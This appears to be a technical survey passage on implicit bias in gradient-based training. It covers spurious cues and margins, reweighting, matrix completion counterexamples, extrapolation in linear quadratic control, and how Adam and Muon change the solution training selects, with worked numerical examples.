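This matters most when the cue is stronger at test time than it was in training. For p = 0.9 the cue weight settles at 0.37, and the input (1, −30) gets a negative score until t is about 10⁵. For p = 0.99 the weight is 0.77, and the error lasts until about 5 × 10¹⁰. The maximum-margin solution would classify this input correctly in both cases.

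Nagarajan and colleagues proved similar bounds for every task in their class that has no geometric skew. To test the effect in networks, they made two copies of each training image, one with the cue agreeing with the label and one with it reversed. They duplicated the agreeing images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication adds no conditions to the margin problem, but a fully connected network on handwritten digits and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 both relied more on the cue after training on the unequal set than on the equal one.

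### Memorizing the exceptions

The reversed example forced the solution (1, 0) because no other feature distinguished it. Suppose it also has a third coordinate of size 6 that is zero in the other examples, such as a mark found in only one photograph. The training inputs are then (1, 3, 0) and (1, −3, 6), and the maximum-margin solution is about (0.18, 0.27, 0.27). Both training examples get a score of 1, but a new reversed input without the mark, (1, −3, 0), gets −0.64. The model has memorized the exception and still uses the cue for everything else. The maximum-margin criterion prefers this solution because its weights have a squared length of 0.18, compared with 1 for the solution that uses only the reliable feature.

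The geometric skew described by Nagarajan and colleagues is a general form of this reduction in weight length. They observed that the shortest weights that separate a set of images get longer as the set grows. Let A be the length needed to fit all the examples with scores of at least 1 using only reliable features, and B the length needed for the reversed examples alone. If few examples are reversed, B is much smaller than A, so the weights can be shorter if they use the cue for the majority and fit the rest separately. For a cue of size 1, they proved that the cue weight is between 1 − 2√(B/A) and A/B − 1. If B/A is 0.04, the cue weight is at least 0.6, and reversing the cue lowers a score by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify an example whose score was 1.

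Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, measured how model size affects error when the training data contain a misleading cue. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognize blond hair, and the misleading cue was gender. In Waterbirds, the task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the misleading cue was the background. They gave rare groups more weight in the loss and recorded the error on the group where the model did worst.

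On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6% and did not fit all its training data. Wider networks fit all of it and had a lower average error, but their worst-group error exceeded 60%. The worst group was blond men, whose training images the wider networks labeled correctly. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and the best model with zero training error had 42.4%.

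Sagawa and colleagues explain this by comparing how much each classifier must memorize. In a linear model with many noise coordinates, a classifier that relies on the cue has to memorize only the minority examples, so its squared norm grows with their number. If the reliable feature is noisier than the cue, a classifier that relies on that feature must memorize a fixed fraction of all examples. They proved that with at least 2,000 majority examples per minority example and enough noise coordinates, the maximum-margin classifier can have a worst-group error of at least 2/3. Without the noise coordinates, a reweighted classifier has a worst-group error below 1/4 in a comparable setting.

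Some rare groups avoid this outcome. *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) reports CIFAR-10 experiments in which accuracy on the minority lagged at first and then caught up, on both training and test images.

### Uniform margins as a remedy

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed that the failure can occur even with fewer parameters than examples. They trained a linear classifier with 300 weights on 1,000 examples. The reliable feature was ±1 and always matched the label, the cue was ±10 and matched it 90% of the time, and the other 298 coordinates were random noise. After training, the classifier was correct on every training example, but it had used the noise to fit those where the cue disagreed with the label. Its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the cue matched the label only 10% of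 the time.

Puli and colleagues attribute this to the margin criterion, which requires every score to reach a minimum but allows some to be much larger. They propose training for uniform margins instead, so that every example has the same score.

Our small example shows the difference if the agreeing examples also vary slightly in the third coordinate. Let the training inputs be (1, 3, 1), (1, 3, −1) and (1, −3, 6). The maximum-margin weights are about (0.27, 0.34, 0.29), with scores of 1.58, 1 and 1. They give the new input (1, −3, 0) a score of −0.74. If all three training scores must instead be equal, the first two examples require w₃ = 0 and the third then requires w₂ = 0, which leaves only the reliable feature. Puli and colleagues proved that equal scores also leave only the reliable feature in their setting whenever there are more examples than weights.

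One way to encourage uniform margins is to add a squared-score penalty to the loss. Puli and colleagues tested four such losses on CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labeled as toxic or not. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.8% to 79.4–82.8% on CelebA, from 70.8% to 75.9–80.5% on Waterbirds, and from 60.1% to 67.8–69.9% on CivilComments. These are averages over only two seeds.

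The theory does not fully explain these gains, because the networks had more parameters than examples, and many solutions then have uniform margins, including some that memorize. For example, the two-example solution (0.18, 0.27, 0.27) above gives both training examples a score of 1 but fails on new reversed inputs. Ordinary training was also sensitive to its settings. On CelebA, changing only the learning rate and weight decay changed its worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points.

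A network can also come to rely on a misleading cue that isn't large. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), the label depends on whether two inputs differ, which no linear function can compute, and a linear cue is correlated with the label. When that correlation is as strong as possible, the cue comes to dominate a two-layer ReLU network and suppresses the true feature.

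### Whether reweighting helps

Giving reversed examples more weight in the loss does not remedy the problem for a linear classifier, because any positive weights lead it to the same direction in the end. A weight of 2 has the same effect as including an example twice, and the second copy adds no new condition to the margin problem. *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) gives a corresponding result for a class of wide networks, although the weights may affect which solution training reaches if several share the best margin.

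Some ways of adding data fail for the same reason. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) notes that a common method, which creates synthetic minority examples by placing new points between existing ones, doesn't change the limit in separable linear classification. If a linear classifier gives two points a score of at least 1, it also gives every point between them a score of at least 1.

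Reweighting can still help before the limit. In the example with unequal groups, reweighting the data to balance the two groups keeps the cue weight at zero from the first step. This removes the statistical skew, but in the other example the limit is still the memorizing solution (0.18, 0.27, 0.27).

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, observed the early benefit of reweighting on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 training images each and two with 10. Without reweighting, a small convolutional network separated the two large classes by step 40, large from small classes by step 150, and the two small classes from each other only at step 183. With reweighting, all three distinctions had improved together by step 70. Their mathematical model reproduces this order of learning, and in the model, training with and without reweighting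 ends with the same outputs on the training data. Because the model treats each example's internal representation as a free parameter, it explains the speed of learning but makes no prediction about new inputs.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, dispute the stronger claim that reweighting cannot help a model that fits its data exactly. They trace the problem to the exponential tail of the logistic loss. If the loss instead falls like 1/z^α for a large score z, low-scoring examples still matter more, but the others keep a lasting influence. Gradient descent on a linear classifier then converges to the direction that minimizes

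Σ vᵢ/(w·xᵢ)^α subject to ‖w‖ = 1 and all scores positive,

where vᵢ is the weight of example i. For the two examples (1, 3, 0) and (1, −3, 6) with α = 1, equal weights still lead to an error on the new reversed input (1, −3, 0). Once the reversed example has more than about 51 times the weight of the other, the new input gets a positive score.

The usual weights, which exactly offset the difference in class frequency, may thus be too small. Wang and colleagues analysed two classes of unequal size with α = 1, and their guarantee of low error requires a weight near the cube of the imbalance ratio. In the same setting, the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 when the imbalance is severe.

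They also continued training networks after reaching 100% training accuracy, with ten seeds per setting, on a CIFAR-10 task with ten cats for every dog and on a small subset of CelebA. Reweighting had little effect with the standard loss. With the heavier-tailed loss, reweighting improved accuracy on both balanced test sets, by up to 9 points over the reweighted standard loss, and larger weights improved it further. So reweighting can help even when a network fits its training data exactly, but only if the weights affect the solution that training on the chosen loss converges to.

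Another option is to discard majority examples, which works with the standard loss because it removes conditions from the margin problem. Sagawa and colleagues cut CelebA to 3.4% of its training images so that all groups were the same size. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the data with reweighting. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%.

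## Matrix completion and control, which minimum norm does not explain

In matrix completion and linear control, gradient descent can select a solution whose norm is far from the smallest. That solution's predictions for unseen inputs then differ greatly from those of the minimum-norm solution. Researchers had hoped that other norms would identify the selected solution in other models, as a norm does in ordinary linear regression and classification.

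### Filling in a matrix

In matrix completion, we know some entries of a matrix and want to predict the rest. The rows might be viewers, the columns films and the entries ratings. The known entries are the training set and the unknown ones the test set. Any values in the unknown positions fit the training data, so prediction needs a further assumption, usually that the matrix has low rank. A rank-one matrix is a column times a row. If its first row is (1, 2) and its second row starts with 3, the second row must be (3, 6). A rank-r matrix is a sum of r rank-one matrices and cannot be written as a sum of fewer.

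Gradient descent on the entries themselves would leave every unknown entry at its starting value, because the loss doesn't depend on it. Suppose instead that we write the matrix as a product, W = W₂W₁, and train both factors. The entry in row i and column j is the dot product of row i of W₂ and column j of W₁, so fitting the known entries changes these rows and columns, and therefore the unknown entries. This model is a two-layer linear network. If the factors are large enough to produce any matrix, the model itself doesn't limit the rank.

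*Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues, 2017) found that gradient descent on such factors still reconstructed low-rank matrices well if it started close to zero and took small steps. One test used a 50 × 50 matrix of rank 2, with 300 random weighted sums of its entries as training data. The solutions had almost the smallest possible nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. Singular values are the sizes of the perpendicular rank-one pieces that make up a matrix, so its rank is the number of nonzero ones.

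Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that, in the limit as the step size and the initialization scale go to zero, gradient descent from any full-rank start converges to the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm. This would extend the ℓ1 result for diagonal networks, because the nuclear norm is the ℓ1 norm of the singular values.

They proved the conjecture for training data whose measurement matrices commute (can be multiplied in any order). Each training value is a weighted sum of the entries of W, and its measurement matrix holds the weights. When these matrices commute, gradient flow from X₀ has the form X = exp(M)·X₀·exp(M), where M is a combination of the measurement matrices. If X₀ is tiny, M must become large to fit the data, and exponentiating it magnifies its largest eigenvalues far more than the others. The theorem usually doesn't apply to matrix completion. In a symmetric matrix,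 for example, the measurement matrices for entries (1, 2) and (2, 2) don't commute.

### Rank grows one step at a time

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) tested the conjecture on 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and 10. When many entries were known, the true matrix was the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm, and products of two or more factors all recovered it. Experiments with plentiful data therefore can't show whether training favors a small nuclear norm or a low rank.

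With fewer known entries, the trained factorizations had a larger nuclear norm than the fit that minimized it, but a lower effective rank, which is a smoothed count of the significant singular values. They also predicted the unknown entries better. The tendency toward low effective rank was stronger with three or four factors than with two. Arora and colleagues note that the 2017 experiments had also produced nuclear norms above the minimum when data were scarce. They extended the proof for commuting measurements to any number of factors, so the existing theory did not explain the effect of depth.

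They found a reason in how the singular values grow. If the N factors start out balanced in size, as they nearly do close to zero, each singular value σ of the product follows

dσ/dt = N · σ^(2 − 2/N) · g,

where g is the rate at which the loss would fall if that rank-one piece grew. Suppose that two pieces have the same g and singular values of 1 and 0.01. Without a factorization (N = 1), they grow at the same speed. With two factors, the larger one grows 100 times as fast, and with three about 464 times as fast. The large pieces can therefore fit the data before the small ones have grown much.

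*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) describes the whole path of training for two factors. In the simplest case, the target matrix is symmetric and every entry is known. Each eigenvalue s then follows ds/dt = 2s(μ − s), where μ is its target value. If the targets are 4 and 1 and both eigenvalues start at 10⁻⁶, the first is halfway to its target at about t = 1.9 and the second at about t = 6.9. At t = 4 they are about 4 and 0.003, so the matrix is almost the best rank-one approximation of the target. This stage lasts longer if the eigenvalues start closer to zero.

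When entries are missing, and under some technical assumptions, gradient flow from an infinitesimal start follows a procedure that Li and colleagues call greedy low-rank learning. The procedure starts with the zero matrix, adds the rank-one piece that reduces the loss fastest, and adjusts the whole matrix until the loss stops falling. It repeats the last two steps until the matrix fits the data exactly. The result tends to have low rank, though a greedy search may not find the lowest rank that fits the data.

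Li and colleagues used this account to construct a counterexample to the nuclear-norm conjecture. In a symmetric 4 × 4 matrix, the known entries are W₁₃ = 1, W₁₄ = 100 and W₂₃ = 100, along with their mirror images. Multiplying the vector (1, 100, 1, 100) by its own transpose gives a rank-one matrix that fits these entries exactly and has a nuclear norm of 20,002. A rank-two matrix also fits them and has the smallest possible nuclear norm, 400. Gradient flow from an infinitesimal start converges to the rank-one matrix, in which the unknown entry W₂₄ is 10,000 rather than the 1 it is in the rank-two matrix. Zhao accordingly describes the conjecture as false in full generality, although related low-rank recovery results hold for measurements that satisfy the restricted isometry property.

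Gradient descent on two factors follows the greedy path closely only when the initialization is very small. Li and colleagues showed that this dependence on scale is much weaker with three or more factors, which makes low rank more likely at the scales practitioners use. Arora and colleagues found in experiments that reducing the initialization scale changed the results for two factors but had no visible effect for three.

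Another explanation for the preference for low rank is geometric. Cohen, Menon and Veraszto (2022), in *Deep Linear Networks for Matrix Completion*, proposed that training from a small initialization favors regions of large volume in the space of product matrices. The factorization determines how volume is measured in this space. The survey *Compressive Sensing* (2026) likewise suggests that gradient flow favors solutions where this volume is largest.

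### An unknown entry that grows without limit

In the 4 × 4 counterexample, training selects a matrix with a large but finite norm. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, constructed a 2 × 2 problem in which the norm can grow forever. The known entries are W₁₂ = 1, W₂₁ = 1 and W₂₂ = 0. Every value x of the remaining entry W₁₁ gives an exact fit:

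| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | x | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 |

The nuclear norm of this matrix is √(x² + 4), which is smallest at x = 0. Other common matrix norms are also smallest there, and keeping any norm near its minimum restricts x to a bounded range. The determinant is −1 for every x, so every exact fit has rank two. At x = 0 both singular values are 1. At x = 10 they are about 10.1 and 0.099, and as x grows further the smaller one approaches zero, so the matrix gets closer to rank one as its norm increases.

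Under gradient flow on two or more balanced factors, the determinant of the product never changes sign. Its absolute value is the product of the singular values, and the growth law above slows a singular value down so much near zero that it can't reach zero in finite time. With common random initializations, the determinant starts positive with probability 1/2. It then stays positive, which means that

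W₁₁W₂₂ > W₁₂W₂₁

throughout training. As the fit improves, the right-hand side approaches 1 and W₂₂ approaches 0, so W₁₁ must grow without limit. Once all three known entries are within 0.1 of their targets, the absolute value of W₁₁ is at least 0.9²/0.1 = 8.1. Once they are within 0.01, it is at least 98.

Training then never reaches an exact fit, although infinitely many exist. As with the logistic loss, the loss can approach zero only if the norm grows without bound. Razin and Cohen proved that the loss approaches zero for two factors whose product starts at a small multiple of the identity matrix, and their experiments showed the same for other initializations and depths. If the determinant starts negative, the argument doesn't apply, because the exact fits also have a negative determinant.

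The effect also occurs when the known entry W₂₂ is small but not zero. If W₂₂ = 0.01, the fit with the smallest nuclear norm has W₁₁ = 0.01, while the rank-one fit has W₁₁ = 100. If the determinant is positive at the start of training, any exact fit that training reaches must have W₁₁ of at least 100. The two fits get closer as W₂₂ increases to 1, where both have W₁₁ = 1.

In the experiments, each run followed the predicted growth for a while and then departed from it. Smaller steps, smaller initial values and more factors strengthened the effect, and going from two factors to three made the largest difference. Razin and Cohen also trained factorizations of tensors, which are arrays with more than two indices, and again found a tendency towards low rank. These factorizations correspond to a type of nonlinear network, so the tendency extends beyond linear networks.

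### When the known entries are not connected

Whether training finds the lowest-rank fit can depend on which entries are known. *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion* (Bai, Zhao and Zhang, 2024) defines the known entries as connected if any two can be joined by a path of known entries, each in the same row or column as the one before. In experiments with two factors and small random starts, training found the lowest-rank fit when the known entries were connected. When they weren't, it generally found neither the lowest-rank fit nor the one with the smallest nuclear norm.

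One of their examples is a 3 × 3 matrix with 1, 3, 3 and 9 in the corners and 5 in the center. The corners share no row or column with the center, so the parameters for the two groups train independently. Training fits the corners first and the center later, and ends at a rank-two matrix even though rank-one fits exist.

As the initialization shrinks toward zero, the final matrix approaches one with rows (1, t, 3), (t, 5, 3t) and (3, 3t, 9), where t = √5·cos θ and θ is the angle between the directions in which the two groups' parameters grow. This angle depends only on the random initialization. All these matrices have a nuclear norm of 15, the smallest possible, so the nuclear norm doesn't determine t. Greedy low-rank learning would set t to 0, but in the experiments t varied with the seed however small the initialization was. The assumptions behind the greedy account fail here because the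 first rank-one matrix that training reaches is not the best one available.

Bai and colleagues proved that training minimizes the nuclear norm when each separate group of known entries fills a complete block, as in this example, provided that training converges to an exact fit in the limit. Their theorem for connected entries assumes that training finds the best fit at each rank before moving to the next, and they have only experimental evidence that connected data make this happen.

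### Training a controller from a few starting states

A controller repeatedly observes the state of a system, such as the position and speed of a robot arm, and chooses an action. Training often covers only a few starting states, and many controllers may handle these equally well. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) studies which one training selects in the linear quadratic regulator, a standard control problem with a linear system and a quadratic cost.

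The state x is a list of D numbers. At each step the controller applies the action u = Kx, and the system moves to

Ax + Bu = (A + BK)x.

The matrices A and B describe the system, and training adjusts K. The cost sums ‖x‖² over the starting state and the next H states, then averages over the starting states used in training. Policy gradient means gradient descent on this cost, here with exact gradients and K initialized at 0.

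Razin and colleagues analysed a version in which the objective doesn't penalise actions and B is an orthogonal matrix, so the controller can move the system to any state in one step. The optimal action from a starting state x₀ moves the system straight to zero, which requires (A + BK)x₀ = 0. If the starting states used in training don't span the whole space, infinitely many controllers satisfy this condition for all of them, because the condition leaves the controller's actions in the perpendicular directions unconstrained. Only K = −B⁻¹A sends every state to zero in one step.

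Razin and colleagues measured extrapolation on a set of perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions missing from the training starts. Their optimality measure is the average over these vectors of ‖(A + BK)x‖², the squared distance of the state from zero after one step. Their cost measure is the average cost of starting from these vectors, minus the lowest possible cost. They divided each measure by its value for a baseline controller that is optimal from the training starts but takes no action in the missing directions. A ratio of 1 means no extrapolation, and 0 means perfect extrapolation.

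### Why the visited states matter

Apart from a constant, the training cost is the sum of ‖(A + BK)x‖² over every state x that the system visits before the last step. Each gradient step changes K by a sum of terms v·xᵀ, where x is a visited state and v is a vector. The visited states therefore play the same role as the training inputs in linear regression. Training does not change K in directions perpendicular to all of them, so the controller takes no action there. In control, however, the system itself produces most of these states.

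Suppose A and B are both the identity matrix. Without any action, the system stays where it started, so the first update to K involves only the training starts. Later states are then combinations of these starts, so later updates also involve only those starts. Training therefore never changes K in a missing direction, and both ratios are exactly 1. From a start in a missing direction, the trained controller does nothing, and the cost is 1 at each of the H steps.

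Now suppose A is a cyclic shift, which moves the system from the first coordinate direction e₁ to e₂, then to e₃, and from the last direction back to e₁. Take B = I, D = 5, H = 20 and a single training start, e₁. With K = 0, the system visits each direction four times before the last step, and the gradient weights each visit by the number of steps that remain. The weights for e₁ are 20, 15, 10 and 5, which sum to 50, while those for e₅ are 16, 11, 6 and 1, which sum to 34.

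With the learning rate of 0.01 that their theorem prescribes for this case, the first gradient step cancels a fraction 2 × 0.01 × 50 = 1 of the motion from e₁, and 0.68 of the motion from e₅. Since the controller now sends e₁ straight to zero, the training cost is at its minimum and training stops. The trained controller and the baseline leave the following distances from zero one step after each start:

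| Starting state | Trained controller | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ (in training) | 0 | 0 |
| e₂ | 0.08 | 1 |
| e₃ | 0.16 | 1 |
| e₄ | 0.24 | 1 |
| e₅ | 0.32 | 1 |

Razin and colleagues proved that both error ratios are at most 4(D − 1)²/(H + D)², which is about 0.10 here. This bound is the square of the largest distance in the table, 0.32. The actual ratios are lower, about 0.05 for the optimality measure and 0.02 for the cost measure. With a longer horizon, the system visits each direction more times, and extrapolation becomes perfect as H goes to infinity.

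The baseline also has the smallest Euclidean norm among the controllers that are optimal from the initial state used in training. In the example, its squared norm is 1, compared with about 3.6 for the trained controller and 5 for the perfect one. The minimum-norm rule from linear regression would therefore predict no extrapolation. Razin and colleagues leave open whether training minimizes some other measure of complexity.

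Matrix completion and control depart from the minimum-norm rule for a similar reason, which is that their predictions are not linear in the parameters. In matrix completion, each entry of the factorized matrix is a sum of products of parameters, and in control, the state after h steps depends on (A + BK)^h. An update can therefore change predictions in directions that the training examples don't span, and its direction depends on the current parameters.

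Training data influence predictions for unseen inputs through shared rows and columns in matrix completion and through trajectories in control. When these links are missing, the starting parameters determine the prediction. They set t in the disconnected matrix and leave the action at zero in the identity system.

### Random and nonlinear systems

The identity and the cyclic shift are extreme cases. Razin and colleagues also considered systems where A has independent Gaussian entries with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√D. In almost any such system, a long enough trajectory from a single starting state spans the whole space. They proved that for any horizon H above 1 and a small enough learning rate η, one step of policy gradient reduces the expected optimality measure to at most 1 − ηH(H − 1)/D times the expected baseline value.

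The guaranteed improvement is extremely small. The learning rate can be at most 1/(4DH(H − 1)·(4H − 1)!!), where the double factorial (4H − 1)!! is the product of all odd numbers up to 4H − 1. For D = 5 and H = 5, the guaranteed reduction is at most about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the baseline. A second version of the theorem holds with high probability and not just on average, but for H = 2 and a probability of 90% it requires a state with more than 12,000 dimensions. The theorem applies only to the first training step and does not cover the cost measure.

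Experiments with D = 5 and H = 5 gave much better results than the theorem guarantees. Over 20 seeds, controllers for random systems extrapolated substantially, though often less than controllers for the cyclic shift, and controllers for the identity system didn't extrapolate. The theory doesn't explain why the random systems usually did worse than the shift.

Razin and colleagues then trained ReLU networks to control two simulated nonlinear systems, a pendulum that had to balance upright and a quadcopter that had to hover at a target position. An untrained network produces almost no control, so early in training both systems fall and pass through lower positions. The trained controllers extrapolated almost perfectly to unseen starting positions below those used in training. The quadcopter controller also extrapolated to starting positions off to the side, but how well it did so depended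 on their distance from the training ones.

Doing well from the training starts did not guarantee this result. By changing the training objective, Razin and colleagues also produced controllers that did equally well from those starts but steered the system to the wrong place from unseen ones. However, the system had fallen to low positions while the successful controllers were being trained, so their success from low starts is weaker evidence about how they would handle states unlike any the system had visited. They suggest choosing training starts that lead to a variety of states.

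## How Adam and Muon change the selected solution

The nearest-fit and maximum-margin results depend on gradient descent moving the weights along the negative gradient. Adam is the standard optimizer for large language models, and Muon is a newer one that developers have used for models with up to a trillion parameters. Both turn the gradient into a different step, so from the same starting weights, data and loss they can reach a different interpolating solution than gradient descent does.

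### Steepest descent under a norm

Which direction lowers the loss fastest depends on how we measure the length of a step. For a gradient g, steepest descent under a norm ‖·‖ finds the vector u that solves

max g·u subject to ‖u‖ ≤ 1,

and then updates the weights to w − ηu. Under the ℓ2 norm, u points along g, which gives gradient descent with steps of fixed length. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. It lets every entry of u be 1 or −1 at no extra cost, so the best choice is the sign of each gradient entry. This method is called sign descent. Under the ℓ1 norm, the whole step goes to the coordinate with the largest gradient.

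For the training input (1, 2) with label 5, the gradient at zero is a negative multiple of (1, 2). The three norms then lead to three exact fits:

| Norm | Direction of movement | Final weights | Prediction at (2, −1) | Prediction at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | (1, 1) | (5/3, 5/3) | 5/3 | 5/3 |
| ℓ1 | (0, 1) | (0, 5/2) | −5/2 | 0 |

Each solution is the exact fit that is smallest under its own norm. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) proved this in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* for sign descent from zero with any single training input x and label y, where the final weights are y·sign(x)/‖x‖₁. The step size must shrink towards zero because sign steps don't get shorter as the error shrinks, so a constant step size would keep overshooting. The step sizes must also sum to infinity, or the weights might stop before reaching the fit.

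Sign descent also depends on the choice of coordinates. If we rotate the axes so that the training input becomes (√5, 0), sign descent changes only the first weight. Rotating the result back gives (1, 2), which is the solution gradient descent finds in either coordinate system.

### The update rules of Adam and Muon

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, m for its gradient and v for the square of its gradient:

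m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g, v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g².

Adam then corrects both averages for having started at zero and subtracts η·m/(√v + ε) from the parameter. The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and common settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. The ratio m/√v is 1 whether a parameter's gradient stays at 0.001 or at 1,000, so Adam behaves much like sign descent. Without ε, its first step is exactly a sign step. In the example, the two gradient entries always have the ratio 1 to 2. Dividing by √v removes that ratio, so without ε Adam also moves along (1, 1), and if it reaches an exact fit, that fit is (5/3, 5/3).

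Muon works on whole weight matrices. It averages the gradient matrix over time (momentum) and computes the singular value decomposition of the average, M = USVᵀ, where the diagonal matrix S holds the singular values. It then orthogonalizes M by replacing every nonzero singular value with 1, and uses UVᵀ as the step, so components with small singular values move the weights as far as those with large ones. Without momentum, Muon is spectral descent, which is steepest descent under the spectral norm (the largest singular value). Developers usually pair Muon with Adam, which updates the parameters that don't form matrices.

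With one training example, the gradient of a linear model is a rank-one matrix, so orthogonalization changes its length but not its direction. Qu and colleagues proved that, in this case, Muon with exact orthogonalization and no momentum reaches the same fit as gradient descent.

Gradient descent and Muon can select different classifiers when the gradient has more than one nonzero singular value. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) uses a single training example, diag(2, 1), with label 1. The classifier is linear, its weights also form a 2 × 2 matrix, and its score is the sum of the products of matching entries in the input and the weights. Gradient descent from zero keeps the weights proportional to diag(2, 1), while exact Muon keeps them proportional to diag(1, 1). Scaled to give the training example a score of 1, the weights are diag(0.4, 0.2) for gradient descent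 and diag(1/3, 1/3) for Muon. The new input diag(2, −3) then scores 0.2 under gradient descent's weights and −1/3 under Muon's, so the two classifiers assign it different labels.

### Margins under other norms

Earlier work proved counterparts of the maximum-margin theorem for linear classifiers on separable data, with the ℓ∞ norm for Adam and the spectral norm for exact Muon. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* extends both results to smooth homogeneous networks. As with gradient descent, the limiting direction is only guaranteed to be a KKT point of the margin problem. That problem uses the ℓ∞ norm of all the parameters for Adam, and the largest spectral norm of any weight matrix for Muon.

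The proof treats training as a continuous process on the full dataset, with a learning rate that shrinks towards zero. In a network of homogeneity degree L, the learning rate must fall faster than t^(1/L − 1) but still have an infinite total over time. The proof also assumes that the direction of the parameters converges and that its margin is positive. Convergence of the direction has been proved for gradient descent but is still an assumption for Adam and Muon.

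The network must also be a smooth function of its parameters, which is true with squared ReLU units but not with ordinary ReLU units. The proof still works for ReLU networks if every unit eventually stays either active or inactive on each training example, but the paper's experiments appeared to violate this condition.

Those experiments used two-layer networks trained on 2,048 images to classify digits as even or odd. Gradient descent reached the largest ℓ2 margin, the sign-based methods the largest ℓ∞ margin, and Muon the largest spectral margin. This held for both ReLU and squared ReLU units. Sign descent with momentum reached a larger ℓ∞ margin than Adam, as expected if Adam's bias comes from its resemblance to sign descent.

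A different norm can help or hurt on new data. *From Geometry to Generalization* (Kim, Song and Yun, 2026) studies linear classifiers for many classes, where each class is a random cloud of points around its own mean. In high dimensions, Adam's weights for a class approach the signs of the entries of its mean, a direction about 37° from the mean. Gradient descent that rescales each class's update to the same length keeps the direction of the mean and makes fewer errors on new points than Adam does. Adam can make fewer errors when the class means and the test noise both vary along the coordinate axes in nearly the same way. Applying the same random rotation to both removes this advantage, so a comparison of optimizers on one representation of the data may not hold for another.

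### When the exact theory fails in practice

The theorem for Adam leaves out the constant ε in the denominator of the update. On separable data the gradient shrinks toward zero, so if ε is included, it eventually dominates the denominator and Adam behaves like gradient descent. This is why an earlier analysis that kept ε but left out momentum obtained the maximum-ℓ2-margin solution.

Wu and colleagues proved a similar result for Muon. Exact orthogonalization is expensive for large matrices, so practical Muon divides the gradient matrix by its ℓ2 norm plus a constant ε and then applies the polynomial

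p(s) = 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

to the singular values five times, a procedure known as Newton–Schulz iteration. This brings moderate singular values near 1. Very small ones are only multiplied by 3.4445 each time, or by about 485 in total. Once the gradient is much smaller than ε, all its singular values fall in this range, so the step is simply a multiple of the gradient. Practical Muon therefore converges to the largest ℓ2 margin, like gradient descent.

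Training may stop at too high a loss to approach this limit, because at the default ε = 10⁻⁷ the approximation becomes accurate only when the gradient's norm is below about 10⁻¹⁰. The theorem also requires a very small step size, below 10⁻⁹ at the default settings with the logistic loss, no momentum and inputs of norm at most 1. In the experiments, however, the weights approached the same limit with a much larger step size of 0.05 and ε = 0.001.

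Setting ε to zero doesn't restore the spectral margin. With ε at zero and the training example diag(2, 1), five rounds of the polynomial give a ratio of the first weight to the second between 0.56 and 0.75, while gradient descent gives 2 and exact Muon gives 1. Wu and colleagues recovered the spectral margin with a cubic polynomial whose number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the training time, reaching 69 at step one million. All these results concern linear classifiers trained on the full dataset.

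Training on a few examples at a time can also prevent sign descent from separating the classes. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, (1, −0.1) in class 1 and (0.1, −1) in class 2. Both inputs have the signs (1, −1) but belong to different classes, so when sign descent trains on one at a time, they push the weights in exactly opposite directions. The classifier then never labels both correctly. On the full dataset, sign descent adds the two gradients and then takes the signs of the sum, and the resulting direction (1, 1) separates the classes.

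Momentum helps because it averages the gradients of several batches before the step. If an epoch has k batches and the entries of every input have absolute values that sum to at most R, Li and colleagues prove that the margin is within 2(1 − β)k(k² − 1)R of the best one, where β is the momentum parameter. With ten batches and β = 0.99, this bound is 19.8R. The best margin can't exceed 2R, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this case. But in an experiment with ten batches, β = 0.99 came close to the largest ℓ2 margin, while β = 0.5 fell clearly short of it. Without momentum, training on batches of one example can lead to a different solution. On a dataset Li and colleagues constructed, the solution it converged to depended on how often each class occurred and not on the sizes of the inputs, although the sizes determine the margin.

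### Misleading cues of different strength

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on handwritten digits with a colored patch in one corner. In training, images of 0 had a red patch and images of 1 and 2 had a green one, so both the digit and the patch predicted the class perfectly. The test images had the colors swapped. A two-layer network trained with SGD labeled 66.6% of them correctly, while one trained with Adam labeled 86% correctly. The SGD network's answers matched those of a linear model on 95.5% of the images, compared with 84% for the Adam network, so the Adam network had learned a less linear rule.

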